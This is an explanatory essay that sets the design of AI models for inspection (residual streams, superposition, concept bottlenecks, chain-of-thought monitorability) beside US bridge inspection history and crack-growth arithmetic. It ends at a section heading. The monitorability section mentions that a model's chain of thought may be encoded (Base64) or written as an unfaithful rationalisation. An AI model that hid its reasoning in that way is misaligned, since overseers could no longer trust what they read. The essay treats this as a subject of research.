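# Building AI systems to be inspectable from the start

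## What it means to build a system for inspection

A system is inspectable by construction when its builders have designed it so that the parts an inspector reads are the parts that produce its behaviour. The alternative is to build the system with other goals in mind and work out afterwards what happens inside it. Bathroom plumbing involves a similar choice. If the plumber runs the pipes behind a removable panel, someone looking for a leak ten years later can take off the panel and look at the joints. If the pipes run behind tile, a moisture meter will often find the leak, but it measures damp plaster, so the person using it has to infer which joint is leaking and may be wrong. However, the panel limits where the pipes can go, and somebody has to pay for it before anything has leaked.

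Developers have mostly built today's large AI models without designing them for inspection. They train a network to perform well, and researchers, often at the same company, then try to find out how it does so. Whether making a network easier to inspect from the start would be worthwhile depends a good deal on what is inside it.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training. Developers start with random weights, run text through the model and measure how badly it predicted each next token. They usually measure this with the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, averaged over the text. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability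 of 50% and 4.6 for one given 1%. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, points out that people design this procedure but don't specify what the model learns from it. The loss does not reward the model for arranging its weights in a way that a person could follow.

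Running the finished model does not change its weights. It produces activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which is 2,880 long in OpenAI's two open models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads (64 in these models) and a block of simple units called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies a weighted mix of their information to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of units, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down.

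Neither component overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something, so the vector at the end of the stack is a plain sum,

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … ,

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and a and m are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the shared channel through which early layers pass results to later ones, and it helps an inspector a great deal, because (setting aside a rescaling step between components) one can take the sum apart and see what each component put in.

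Researchers can sometimes understand what a model's parts do. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example from a small two-layer model with only attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. One head records at each position which token came just before, so the position holding C also stores the information that B preceded it. At the second B, another head uses this information to attend to the position holding C, and raises C's probability. A small set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour in this way is called a circuit, and finding circuits is much of post-hoc researchers' work.

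A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. This lets the model write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and use them to reach its answer. The chain of thought has recently become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to training after the initial phase and to extra computation at the time of use, and much of that extra computation goes into writing these steps. The chain of thought seems easy for an overseer to inspect because it is in ordinary language, unlike the 2,880 numbers in the residual stream, which are very hard to read.

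### Three concepts in two numbers

Suppose a network must record three concepts (dogs, tax law and Portuguese) using only two numbers. With one number per concept, it could record only two of them. It can record all three if it gives each concept a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax law and (−0.5, −0.87) for Portuguese. To record several concepts at once, it adds their directions. To read a concept back, it multiplies each stored number by the corresponding number in that concept's direction and adds the products. A common nonlinear function, the ReLU, then replaces negative readings with zero.

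| Concepts present | Stored pair | Readings (dogs, tax, Portuguese) | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dogs | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dogs and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when three occur together, none is recovered. The scheme is useful if the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in most text. But an inspector who watches only the first stored number and sees −0.5 cannot tell whether the text is about tax or in Portuguese. Superposition is this packing of many concepts into overlapping directions, so that a single unit represents several concepts.

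The triangle comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained very small networks to squeeze artificial features into too few dimensions and recover them. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, training kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, four survived, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% all five did, in a pentagon. For a network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss roughly as

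Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)² ,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features and the second grows as their directions overlap. In that purely linear case, representing more features than there are dimensions never pays. The ReLU changes the balance, because a negative overlap costs nothing while only one feature is active: it wipes out the two readings of −0.5 in the first row of the table.

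Later work with the same toy model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), distinguishes a partial regime, where directions overlap and some features are still not represented, from a full one, where every feature has a direction. Large language models seem closer to the full regime. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that these models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and they found strong superposition in four families of open models. They also give the smallest possible value for the largest overlap among ν directions in m dimensions, √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). For three directions in two dimensions, this is the 0.5 in the table. For 50,000 directions in 2,880 dimensions, it is about 0.02, so a wide model can represent many more features than it has dimensions with little overlap between them.

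Tokens are easy to count, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a large model. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because units with several meanings can also arise when a network has enough room for every feature. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, stronger superposition gave lower loss at the same width. If the hypothesis is right, then, training has reason to favour superposition even though it makes a network harder to inspect.

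### What counts as built in

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of designs, distinguishes built-in from post-hoc interpretability by causal necessity. An interpretable component counts as built in if it lies on the path that produces the output, so changing it directly changes the output. Post-hoc interpretability applies tools to a trained model to work out what it computes.

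To pass the test, the parts people inspect must be interpretable and must lie on the path the model uses to compute its answer. Many units in an ordinary network lie on that path, but superposition makes them very hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can give many of those features a plausible label, which makes the autoencoder a fairly good tool for inspecting a model. But the model computed its answer without those features, and the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately. A concept bottleneck meets both requirements because the model's prediction must pass through a layer of human-named concepts.

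Post-hoc research can also be causal. Researchers switch off an attention head, or replace its activations with those from another input, and watch how the output changes. Gao and colleagues grant that this gives stronger evidence than correlation does, at least locally, and complain mainly that the findings are too fine-grained to add up to an account of the whole model. The distinction between post-hoc work and building for inspection is whether the part of the model that carries a label also performs the computation the label describes.

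The test is also quite easy to pass. Some designs recover performance by letting the prediction draw on a side channel of unlabelled numbers next to the named concepts. Changing a concept still changes the output, so Gao and colleagues count these hybrids as built in, with partial fidelity. A component would pass whether it carried a twentieth of the effect or all of it, and an auditor would want to know which. Barez and colleagues prefer to speak of a spectrum, and their example of the softmax linear unit shows why. This modified nonlinear function makes the units of a layer compete, so that a few large activations dominate. More of the units became readable, but other concepts survived in the small activations that the competition had pushed down, and a later normalisation step could scale them up again. The readable units did affect the output, but some of the information bypassed them.

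### Access, legibility, faithfulness, coverage

Someone who calls an AI system transparent may mean any of four things, and each can be present while the other three are missing.

Access means that an inspector can read, and preferably change, the weights and activations. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, offers full access. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as having 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, public since 26 July. Anyone with the hardware can read every parameter, but reading them doesn't show why the model gave a particular answer. Faithfulness and coverage are properties of an explanation, and the file contains no explanation, even though it is trivially a complete and accurate description of the model.

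Legibility is whether a person can follow what they are reading. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines it for chains of thought, separately from whether the reasoning is correct or even relevant. In one test, the researchers took a good chain of thought for balancing a chemical reaction and cut everything except a stated intention to solve the problem. The remaining text is fully legible, but it doesn't show the model's internals, include any of the steps or explain where the answer came from.

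An explanation has full coverage if it contains everything that went into the result. For a chain of thought, Emmons and colleagues ask whether a reader with the user's expertise could get from the text to the answer without adding any substantial step. A complete derivation in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, has full coverage because decoding it would recover every step, but it isn't legible. If the problem was easy, the model may have reached the answer without the derivation and produced it as a rationalisation, in which case it isn't faithful either.

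Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It can be tested by changing the model and checking whether the explanation predicted the result. If a circuit produces a behaviour, switching the circuit off should destroy the behaviour, and switching off everything else should preserve it. Suppose a developer keeps the weights private but publishes a list of attention heads and reports that disabling them had the predicted effect. The claim is faithful as far as it goes, but outsiders still can't access the weights, don't know what those heads compute, and can't be sure that other parts don't contribute. This last gap is normal, because Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

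Legibility and coverage are much easier to measure than faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the chains of thought of five models on hard problems the models had solved, and all five scored above 95% on both properties. They do not claim to have measured faithfulness, which they think nobody can measure directly until a model's internal computation can be fully interpreted. They argue instead that on a hard enough task, a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. That is a reason to expect the text to matter, but it has little bearing on tasks the model can do without writing anything.

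### Where the idea comes from

The argument for building in interpretability predates today's language models. Its best-known statement is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which covers predictions in courts, hospitals and lending. Rudin criticised the practice of fitting a second, simpler model to imitate a black box model and presenting it as an explanation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, and that a model can closely match another's outputs while using quite different inputs. Outsiders could not check the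 COMPAS formula because it was secret.

Rudin's general argument is that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and nobody would need the original. This is a little hasty because it treats faithfulness and coverage as the same thing. A description can be incomplete without being wrong, and a circuit that accounts for 70% of a behaviour may be right about that 70%. The argument is much stronger against imitation models, which were its target.

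Rudin's remedy was to use models that people can read in the first place, at little or no cost in accuracy where the data come as meaningful variables. Text does not come that way, and for a long time the readable models were too weak for language. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, carry the demand over to large models anyway. They want modularity, sparsity and "audit hooks" (permanent records of internal states) as constraints on the design from the outset, though theirs is a position paper and reports no such model. Gao and colleagues sort the designs that people have actually tried into five families:

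- Functional transparency builds the model from operations that a person can read one by one, as in an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one per input variable.
- Concept alignment ties internal units to concepts that people can name, and the concept bottleneck is the standard case.
- Representational decomposability splits the internal vector into independent pieces, for instance by giving each word several fixed "sense" vectors and predicting from a weighted sum of them.
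- Explicit modularization divides the network into separate modules and adds a router that selects which of them handle a given input.
- Latent sparsity induction keeps the standard architecture but trains it so that few weights or units take part in any one computation, in the hope that small separate circuits form.

Researchers have tested most of these only at small or moderate scale, and they disagree somewhat about what belongs on the list. Barez and colleagues separate concept bottlenecks from interpretability by design, arguing that a bottleneck imposes meanings while sparsity and modularity impose structure. The distinction matters to an auditor because a list of concepts fixed in advance cannot reveal one that nobody thought to include. A sparse or modular network can reveal such a concept, but its parts are unlabeled, so someone has to work out after training what each one does.

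## How inspection rules pushed bridge design toward redundancy

Several decades before AI developers, bridge engineers in the United States had to choose between designing structures for inspection and inspecting whatever they had built. From the 1970s onward, they built fewer bridges that could collapse if one part broke. Over the same period, inspecting such bridges became legally required and expensive. The expense clearly influences designers today, but it probably did not start the move away from these bridges.

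### The Silver Bridge

At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, the bridge carrying U.S. Route 35 over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, collapsed within about a minute. Forty-six people died, and 31 of the 37 vehicles on the bridge fell with it. The Silver Bridge, as locals knew it, was a suspension bridge whose deck hung from two chains of steel eyebars instead of wire cables. An eyebar is a long flat bar with a hole at each end. *America’s Deadliest Bridge Failure* (2018), a Decatur Professional Development course for engineers, compares the design to a bicycle chain. The bars were a foot wide and 2 inches thick and lay side by side in pairs. Steel pins 11 inches across ran through their 27-inch eyes and joined each pair to the next.

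Investigators approached the wreck as they would an air crash. Wiles and Nishanian (1970), in *Reassembly of Point Pleasant Bridge*, describe how crews laid out the salvaged steel on a 25-acre site and matched the broken ends, sometimes with plaster casts. The crews found the missing piece of the eye of bar 330, but after three rounds of dredging they still had not recovered the pin that had held it.

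According to the National Transportation Safety Board's official account, *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, the collapse began at bar 330, at the first joint west of the Ohio tower. The lower half of the bar's eye snapped in a brittle fracture, the upper half tore, and the bar came away from the chain. The other bar of the pair then slipped off the pin, and the chain parted.

Bennett and Mindlin (1973), in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, concluded that the crack that caused the collapse had grown to a depth of only ⅛ inch (about 3 mm) in 40 years. It had crossed less than 2% of the roughly 8 inches between the pin hole and the outer edge of the eye's lower half. That was enough to break the eye because the stress around the hole was high and the steel had low toughness, meaning it offered little resistance to the spread of an existing crack. According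 to The Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330*, water could pool at the bottom of the hole and corrode the stressed metal, and the near-freezing air that evening made the steel especially brittle.

Inspectors could not see the crack because solid end caps, held on by bolts through the centre of the pin, enclosed the joint. The Open University shows this arrangement in a surviving example. The NTSB concluded that no inspection method known at the time could have found the flaw without taking apart the joint, which was holding up the bridge. The designers had no particular reason to worry about such a crack, because in 1927 nobody knew that steels of this kind could crack through stress corrosion or corrosion fatigue in ordinary rural air.

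Each link in the chain had two bars, but neither could serve as a spare, because the loss of one left the pull on the pin lopsided and the other could not stay on. The rest of the bridge also depended on the chain, since its towers stood on rocker seats that let them tilt. Structure magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* quotes the investigators' interim judgement that total collapse was certain once the chain had separated. The bridge had no spare load path (the series of members through which a structure carries weight to the ground) and so no redundancy, the ability to keep working after one part fails.

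### From one collapse to a class of bridges

Congress responded in 1968 with an act that required national standards for bridge inspection. From 1971, when the standards took effect, inspectors had to visit bridges every two years. A 1970 act had limited the standards to the federal-aid highway system, and a 1978 act extended them to every public road bridge longer than 20 feet (Lloyd, Bonachera Martín and colleagues, 2018, *Member-Level Redundancy of Built-Up Steel Axially Loaded Members*). Bridges got the same kind of inspection whether they had two main girders or six.

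The distinction between them came from rules on fabrication. In 1978 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the country's bridge specifications, published its first fracture control plan. The plan set minimum toughness for steel and restricted welding practices and certain details. According to the National Academies' *Fracture-Critical System Analysis for Steel Bridges* (2018), the plan also established the term "fracture-critical". A fracture-critical member is a steel part in tension whose failure would probably bring down part or all of the bridge.

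Special inspection of these members followed the 1983 collapse of the Mianus River Bridge, which carried Interstate 95 in Connecticut, but sources disagree about how quickly. *Engineers Await Tragedy's Inevitable Impacts*, a 2007 article in the construction magazine ENR, dates the new rule to 1983. Lloyd and colleagues attribute it to a 1987 act and say the 24-month interval first appeared in a federal coding guide in December 1995. The later dates are more likely to be right because Lloyd and colleagues cite the statutes.

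The inspections are "hands-on", meaning the inspector gets within arm's length of every critical part. As of 2018 an owner could get permission to extend the interval between routine inspections to 48 months, but not the interval between hands-on ones. Hands-on inspections applied to a small minority of bridges. IRE's *Many US bridges old, risky and rundown* summarises a 2013 Associated Press analysis that counted 20,808 fracture-critical bridges out of 607,380.

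### Three ways to survive a break

Lwin (2012), in *Clarification of Requirements for Fracture Critical Members*, a memo from the federal Office of Bridge Technology, distinguishes three sources of redundancy. One is load path redundancy, which comes from having several main members side by side. If n parallel girders share a load equally and one breaks, each remaining girder carries n/(n − 1) times its previous load, assuming they still share equally. That is twice as much in a two-girder bridge and 1.25 times as much in a five-girder bridge. In real bridges, the load on the nearest girders rises more than this because they take most of the extra load. In a two-girder bridge, the remaining girder is also at one edge of the deck, so the deck tends to tip. When two of the three girders in Milwaukee's Hoan Bridge failed in December 2000, the deck sagged 4 feet, but the third girder held it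 up until a controlled demolition two weeks later.

Structural redundancy (called system redundancy in current rules) comes from the whole bridge acting together. If a girder runs continuously over several piers, the spans on either side can help hold up a broken one, while the deck and cross-bracing pass load to the other girder. Engineers tested this on a two-girder interstate bridge in Albuquerque that was due for demolition, using a torch to cut through one girder in the middle of the centre span. According to the National Academies report, the bridge sank 11⁄16 inch under its own weight and another ½ inch under an 82,000-pound truck, and none of the monitored steel yielded. However, the engineers had propped up the girder during the cut and released it slowly, so the test did not reproduce the jolt of a sudden fracture.

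Internal redundancy is a property of a single member. If a fabricator rivets or bolts a beam together from separate plates, a crack that runs through one plate tends to stop at its edge. In 1998 a fracture went through an entire plate of a main girder in the Hastings Bridge in Minnesota but did not enter the neighbouring plates. In a welded beam, the metal is continuous, so there are no plate edges to stop a crack.

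For a long time regulators gave credit mainly for the first kind. Engineers classed a bridge as fracture-critical by its layout, without having to calculate what would happen if a member broke. This was simple but left the boundary rather arbitrary. In a 2005 survey, transport agencies all agreed that bridges with two plate girders had fracture-critical members, but disagreed about bridges with three.

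### The bill for a nonredundant bridge

Using fewer, larger members can make a bridge cheaper to build, but if this makes the bridge fracture-critical, its owner must pay for hands-on inspections for as long as it stands. These inspections need qualified specialists, lifts that can reach under the deck, and usually lane closures. *Redundancy of Steel Bridges* (Farris, 2023), a presentation for the Texas Department of Transportation, mentions further difficulties: night work, long waits for a gap between trains, and bad air inside closed steel boxes.

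Farris puts the annual cost for Texas's 900 such bridges at $12 million for inspection and $3.75 million for traffic control, or $35,000 for each of the 450 inspections a year. Some of that money would be spent on routine inspection anyway. Purdue University's *In service inspection frequency for non load path redundant bridges* estimates that a fracture-critical inspection typically costs two to five times as much as an inspection of a bridge without fracture-critical members. By that ratio, the classification adds roughly $17,500 to $28,000 to each inspection. Over a 75-year design life with an inspection every two years, that would total about $650,000 to $1 million before discounting.

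An inspection may cost drivers more than it costs the agency. The Transportation Pooled Fund's *Member-level Redundancy in Built-up Steel Members*, a research project that several states paid for, reports a Texas estimate that closing a lane in an urban area costs the public about $11,000 an hour. At that rate, closing one lane for eight hours would cost $88,000, more than twice the agency's average bill. That figure is probably too high for a closure at night, and the agency's accounts never include the cost to the public. Traffic queues also cause crashes, so closing a lane for an inspection puts some drivers at risk.

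State agencies have responded to these costs with instructions for designers. *Nonredundant Steel Tension Members in Design* (Schiff, 2023), an Illinois Department of Transportation memo to all bridge designers, explains the expense of hands-on inspection and how to avoid the classification that triggers it. Illinois expects new bridges to have no nonredundant steel tension members. Where a designer can't provide load path redundancy, the members "should be designed as system or internally redundant whenever possible", with the stated aim of reducing inspection costs. The designer must submit a signed analysis and label the members on the plans.

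Texas went further for steel straddle bents, the beams that span a road or railway to support a bridge above it. Since 2023 it has required every new one to be redundant. Farris's examples include a Connecticut design with three parallel girders in place of a single beam, and a box beam with a bolted bottom flange. University of Texas researchers notched the box beam and loaded it until it fractured, and the bolted joint stopped the crack from spreading to the next piece.

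### How critical the members turned out to be

The classification rested on a prediction that the bridge would probably fall if the member broke. That prediction was often wrong. The National Academies report, written for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), lists eight bridges that stayed up despite serious damage to such members. In 1976, a tugboat captain discovered a fracture in the Neville Island Bridge near Pittsburgh while drivers crossed overhead, unaware of it. In 2013, a ship hit the Mathews Bridge in Florida and severed one of its main tension members, but the bridge did not sag visibly. NCHRP cites at most two documented cases in which the failure of a fracture-critical member left a bridge immediately unusable.

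This tally probably understates how often bridges survive, because the records include every collapse but miss fractures that nobody notices. Six of the eight survivors had girders that ran continuously over several spans, so they are good evidence about similar bridges but weak evidence about simple spans or eyebar chains. The tally also omits the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis, a nonredundant truss that fell in 2007 and killed 13 people. ENR's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse* reports the official cause as a design error in the gusset plates, which join the members. Inspecting tension members for cracks would not have addressed connections that were too weak from the start, but a spare load path might have saved the bridge.

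Regulators began to correct the classification in 2012, when Lwin's memo allowed owners to use detailed analysis to show that a bridge would survive the complete fracture of a member. Such a member became a "system-redundant member" and no longer needed the special inspections. The owner had to keep the analysis on file and revise it if the bridge deteriorated or its loads changed. The steel also had to meet the standards of the 1978 fracture control plan, which ruled out many older bridges. Lwin refused the same exemption for internal redundancy because a crack in one plate of a bolted beam would probably go unnoticed without a hands-on inspection.

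The memo did not specify how to do the analysis, and the 2018 report supplied a method. Engineers build a finite element model, which divides the bridge into small pieces and computes the forces between them, and then break the member in the model. When a member snaps, the structure bounces before it settles, so the method needs the peak stress as well as the final one. The report measures the difference as

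D = (σ_max − σ_final) / σ_final ,

where σ is the stress in a surviving member. A full-scale test in Texas on a bridge with two steel box girders gave a D of 0.3, so the stress briefly rose 30% above its final level. The bridge has to pass one check for the moment of fracture, including this bounce, and another for the period of ordinary traffic before anyone discovers the break. NCHRP's screening rules exclude bridges with details known to cause trouble, so an owner can't use a model to excuse them from inspection.

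New federal standards in 2022 recognised all three kinds of redundancy and replaced the term "fracture-critical member" with "nonredundant steel tension member". Many owners had taken the old name as a sign that a fracture was coming. AISC, the American steel construction institute, stresses in its guidance that the fabrication rules stayed the same and that owners may still choose nonredundant designs if they accept the inspections.

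| Type of member | Special steel and fabrication | Inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load path redundant (three or more main members) | No | Routine |
| System redundant | Yes | Routine |
| Internally redundant | Yes | Its own special requirements |
| Nonredundant | Yes | Hands-on, normally every 24 months |

### How much the inspection rules explain

The Silver Bridge collapse, rather than the added cost of inspection rules, is the most likely reason engineers first moved away from nonredundant bridges. In the 2007 ENR article, Kelley Rehm, who managed AASHTO's programme on bridges, recalls that designers in the 1960s favoured light, economical bridges with few members, and that "since the early 70s" they had stopped building nonredundant ones. If so, the change began before the 1978 plan and more than a decade before the special inspections. The 1971 inspection standards can't explain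 it either, because they gave no advantage to a bridge with more girders.

Rehm's recollection oversimplifies the change, however. Engineers seem to have moved away from nonredundant members gradually and kept them where they were useful, as on tightly curved ramps. Texas has more than 480 spans with twin box girders, a type that counted as fracture-critical, and the drawings for the one in the Texas test date from 1996, according to *Fracture Critical Steel Twin Tub Girder Bridges* (Hurlebaus, Mander and colleagues, 2018). Illinois would have had little need for its 2023 memo if designers had given up nonredundant members fifty years earlier.

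The design code also discouraged nonredundant bridges. AASHTO's specification multiplies the design load by as little as 0.95 for redundant structures and as much as 1.05 for nonredundant ones, so at the extremes a nonredundant bridge must resist about 11% more load. Tougher steel and stricter welding rules made fractures less likely whether or not a bridge was redundant, and according to the National Academies report they do not add very much to the price. They may well be much of the reason later collapses were rare. There is less reason to credit hands-on inspection, because a 2005 review found that inspectors could not have prevented the overwhelming majority of fractures in steel bridges, which did not come from visible crack growth.

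American researchers found no fracture-critical category in foreign codes and no stigma on nonredundant bridges, which engineers there design and inspect by the same criteria as any other bridge. Those engineers know the same mechanics, so the American aversion to nonredundant bridges must come largely from conditions specific to the United States. The cost of inspection could explain it, but so could the alarming label, the code factor or the memory of collapses at home, and this rough comparison can't distinguish between them.

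The best evidence that inspection costs matter to owners comes from the reclassification. A member that qualifies as system redundant still needs the special steel and fabrication, so its owner mainly avoids the hands-on inspection. Owners have worked hard to qualify. Texas research on twin box girders, published in 2010, led to a method that federal regulators approved in 2019, and TxDOT's *System Redundancy Evaluation for Steel Twin Tub Girders* now requires the analysis for every bridge of the type. The price of steel and the fabrication rules cannot explain that effort, since both requirements remain. Some of the effort only produced better calculations, because a twin-girder bridge that passes the analysis may have the same girders as before. The new straddle bents are a clearer case of inspection costs changing what people build, because a designer who would once have drawn a single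 welded beam now has to find another arrangement.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the evidence is mostly agencies explaining their own policies, not counts of new bridges by type before and after each rule. There is also still pressure toward less redundant designs. Another Transportation Pooled Fund project aimed to make two-girder designs acceptable through tougher steel and better analysis, with the promise of significant savings on medium and long spans. Some owners would probably build such bridges if they could do so without the extra inspections.

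## Why engineers design for access and for slow, visible damage

Inspecting a bridge every 24 months is useful only if damage stays visible long enough for an inspector to find it before it becomes dangerous. The crack that brought down the Silver Bridge was ⅛ inch deep and sat inside a closed joint, so more frequent inspections would not have caught it. Designers can give inspectors more time by making cracks grow more slowly, choosing steel that tolerates longer cracks, or arranging the bridge so that inspectors find cracks sooner. Engineers can estimate how much time each approach adds.

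### How much time a crack allows

Every heavy truck that crosses a bridge stretches the steel, which then relaxes. Stress concentrates at the tip of any crack, and each cycle can lengthen the crack very slightly. Mertz (2012), in *Steel Bridge Design Handbook*, explains that welded steel inevitably contains cracks or crack-like flaws, so engineers don't assume any delay before a crack starts to grow. The crack grows steadily until it reaches a critical size, and then the steel fractures without any increase in stress.

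Design of Machinery (2021), a standard textbook, gives the usual formula for steady growth, known as Paris' law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m , where ΔK = Δσ√(πa) .

Here a is the crack length in inches and N is the number of loading cycles, so da/dN is the crack growth per cycle. The stress range Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, in ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch). The stress intensity range ΔK combines the stress range with the crack length to measure how severely each cycle loads the crack tip. The textbook's ΔK also includes a factor β for the shape of the crack and the part, which is 1 in the example below. Researchers find the constants C and m by testing. For ferrite-pearlite steels, which include ordinary structural steel, *Fatigue-Crack Propagation in Steels of Various Yield Strengths* gives m = 3 and C = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ as conservative values.

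Suppose 2,000 trucks a day each put a stress range of 6 ksi on a girder with a 1-inch crack. ΔK is then 6√π, or 10.6, and the crack grows by about 0.0000004 inch per truck, which is a third of an inch per year. By the time the crack is 4 inches long, ΔK has doubled and the crack is growing eight times as fast. Adding up the growth from a starting length a₀ to a critical length a₁ gives

N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁) / (C Δσ³ π^(3/2)) .

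| Inspectors can find the crack at | The steel fractures at | Time between | Inspections in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 inch | 4 inches | 3.2 years | 1 or 2 |
| 1 inch | 9 inches | 4.2 years | 2 or 3 |
| ¼ inch | 4 inches | 9.5 years | 4 or 5 |

Tougher steel adds only a year in this example because a long crack grows quickly. The critical length rises with the square of toughness, so going from 4 to 9 inches takes steel 1.5 times as tough. Finding the crack at a quarter of an inch instead of 1 inch adds more than six years, the time it takes to grow from one length to the other.

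These times are approximate. For a crack at the edge of a wide plate, β is about 1.12, which shortens all of them by nearly 30% and leaves the first only slightly longer than the inspection interval. But 6 ksi is a high stress range to assume. Sherman, Collins and Connor, in *A Potential Framework for Exploiting the Benefits of High-Toughness Steel*, treat 3 ksi as realistic, based on measurements from bridges in service. The crack growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress range, so halving the range makes each time eight times as long and increases the 3.2 years to about 25. A designer who uses more steel or avoids details that concentrate stress may therefore gain more time than either toughness or access would provide.

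Toughness is much more valuable when the critical crack would otherwise be too small to find. Sherman and colleagues note that a designer who specifies the steel also sets the crack size that inspectors must be able to detect. In tests they cite, one high-performance steel could tolerate cracks 20 times as large as those tolerated by steel that barely met the bridge specification. That would increase a critical crack size of ⅛ inch to 2½ inches, which an inspector has a reasonable chance of seeing.

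Sherman and colleagues would replace the fixed 24-month interval with one based on this kind of calculation. In their main example, a crack takes 84 years to grow from ⅛ inch to a critical 1.3 inches, so an owner who wants ten chances to find it could inspect every eight years. But the crack takes about 50 of those years to grow from ⅛ to ¼ inch, so it would be too small to see on most of the ten visits. They acknowledge that visual inspection probably wouldn't find it reliably in the first 80 years, and recommend magnetic or ultrasonic testing instead.

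### How well inspectors find cracks

The table assumes that inspectors always find a crack once it reaches a certain length, which is far from true. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) tested this at Purdue University in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*. They built a mock highway bridge and hung steel specimens about 25 feet above the ground, under a wooden deck that shaded them and among braces that obstructed the inspectors. Thirty trained inspectors went up in a lift and searched 147 painted specimens for 70 known cracks between ½ inch and 5⅜ inches long, taking just over four hours on average.

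The average inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst found 22. Inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting a 1-inch crack, and a 90% chance only when a crack was 5½ inches long. They also reported an average of 90 cracks that did not exist, each of which could lead to expensive further testing on a real bridge. Those who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks, and experienced inspectors did slightly worse than newer ones. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell later had inspectors examine the same specimens using drones, and the results again varied widely.

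These figures make the 3.2-year case look worse. If an inspector visits when the crack is 1 inch long and misses it, it will be about 2.1 inches long at the next visit. The Purdue results suggest roughly a 70% chance of finding it then. If the inspector misses it again, it will be 4 inches long after another 14 months, before the third visit. If the two inspections were independent, both would miss the crack about 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some cracks are hard for everybody to see. All 30 inspectors missed the same three Purdue cracks, one of which was 3¼ inches long.

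The Purdue trial included no quarter-inch cracks, and inspectors found fewer than half of the cracks between ½ inch and 1 inch. The 9.5 years in the table therefore depend on someone having enough access to clean the steel and use a magnetic or ultrasonic test.

Access made a large difference in the trial. The first 11 inspectors also examined the bridge from the ground, some with binoculars, and found an average of 4% of the cracks. The bottom flange completely hid some cracks from below. The steel's surface also seemed to matter, because the same inspectors found only 11% of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust. That test was somewhat unfair because rust gradually covered the cracks. Traffic on a real bridge would keep flexing them and exposing fresh metal.

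Inspectors did even worse in an earlier federal study. Moore, Phares and colleagues (2001), in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, had 49 state inspectors complete ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. According to the Federal Highway Administration's summary, inspectors correctly identified crack indications in only 3.9% of weld inspections. The results were probably worse than Purdue's partly because the Purdue inspectors were searching only for cracks, while the state inspectors were assessing whole bridges. The state inspectors also disagreed about general condition, giving each part of a bridge four or five different ratings on average. Their success in finding defects was correlated with the accessibility of the structure, their comfort with heights and access equipment, and their use of a flashlight. These correlations are weaker evidence than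 an experiment that varied access alone, but they suggest that better access helps inspectors find defects.

### Designs that hid the damage

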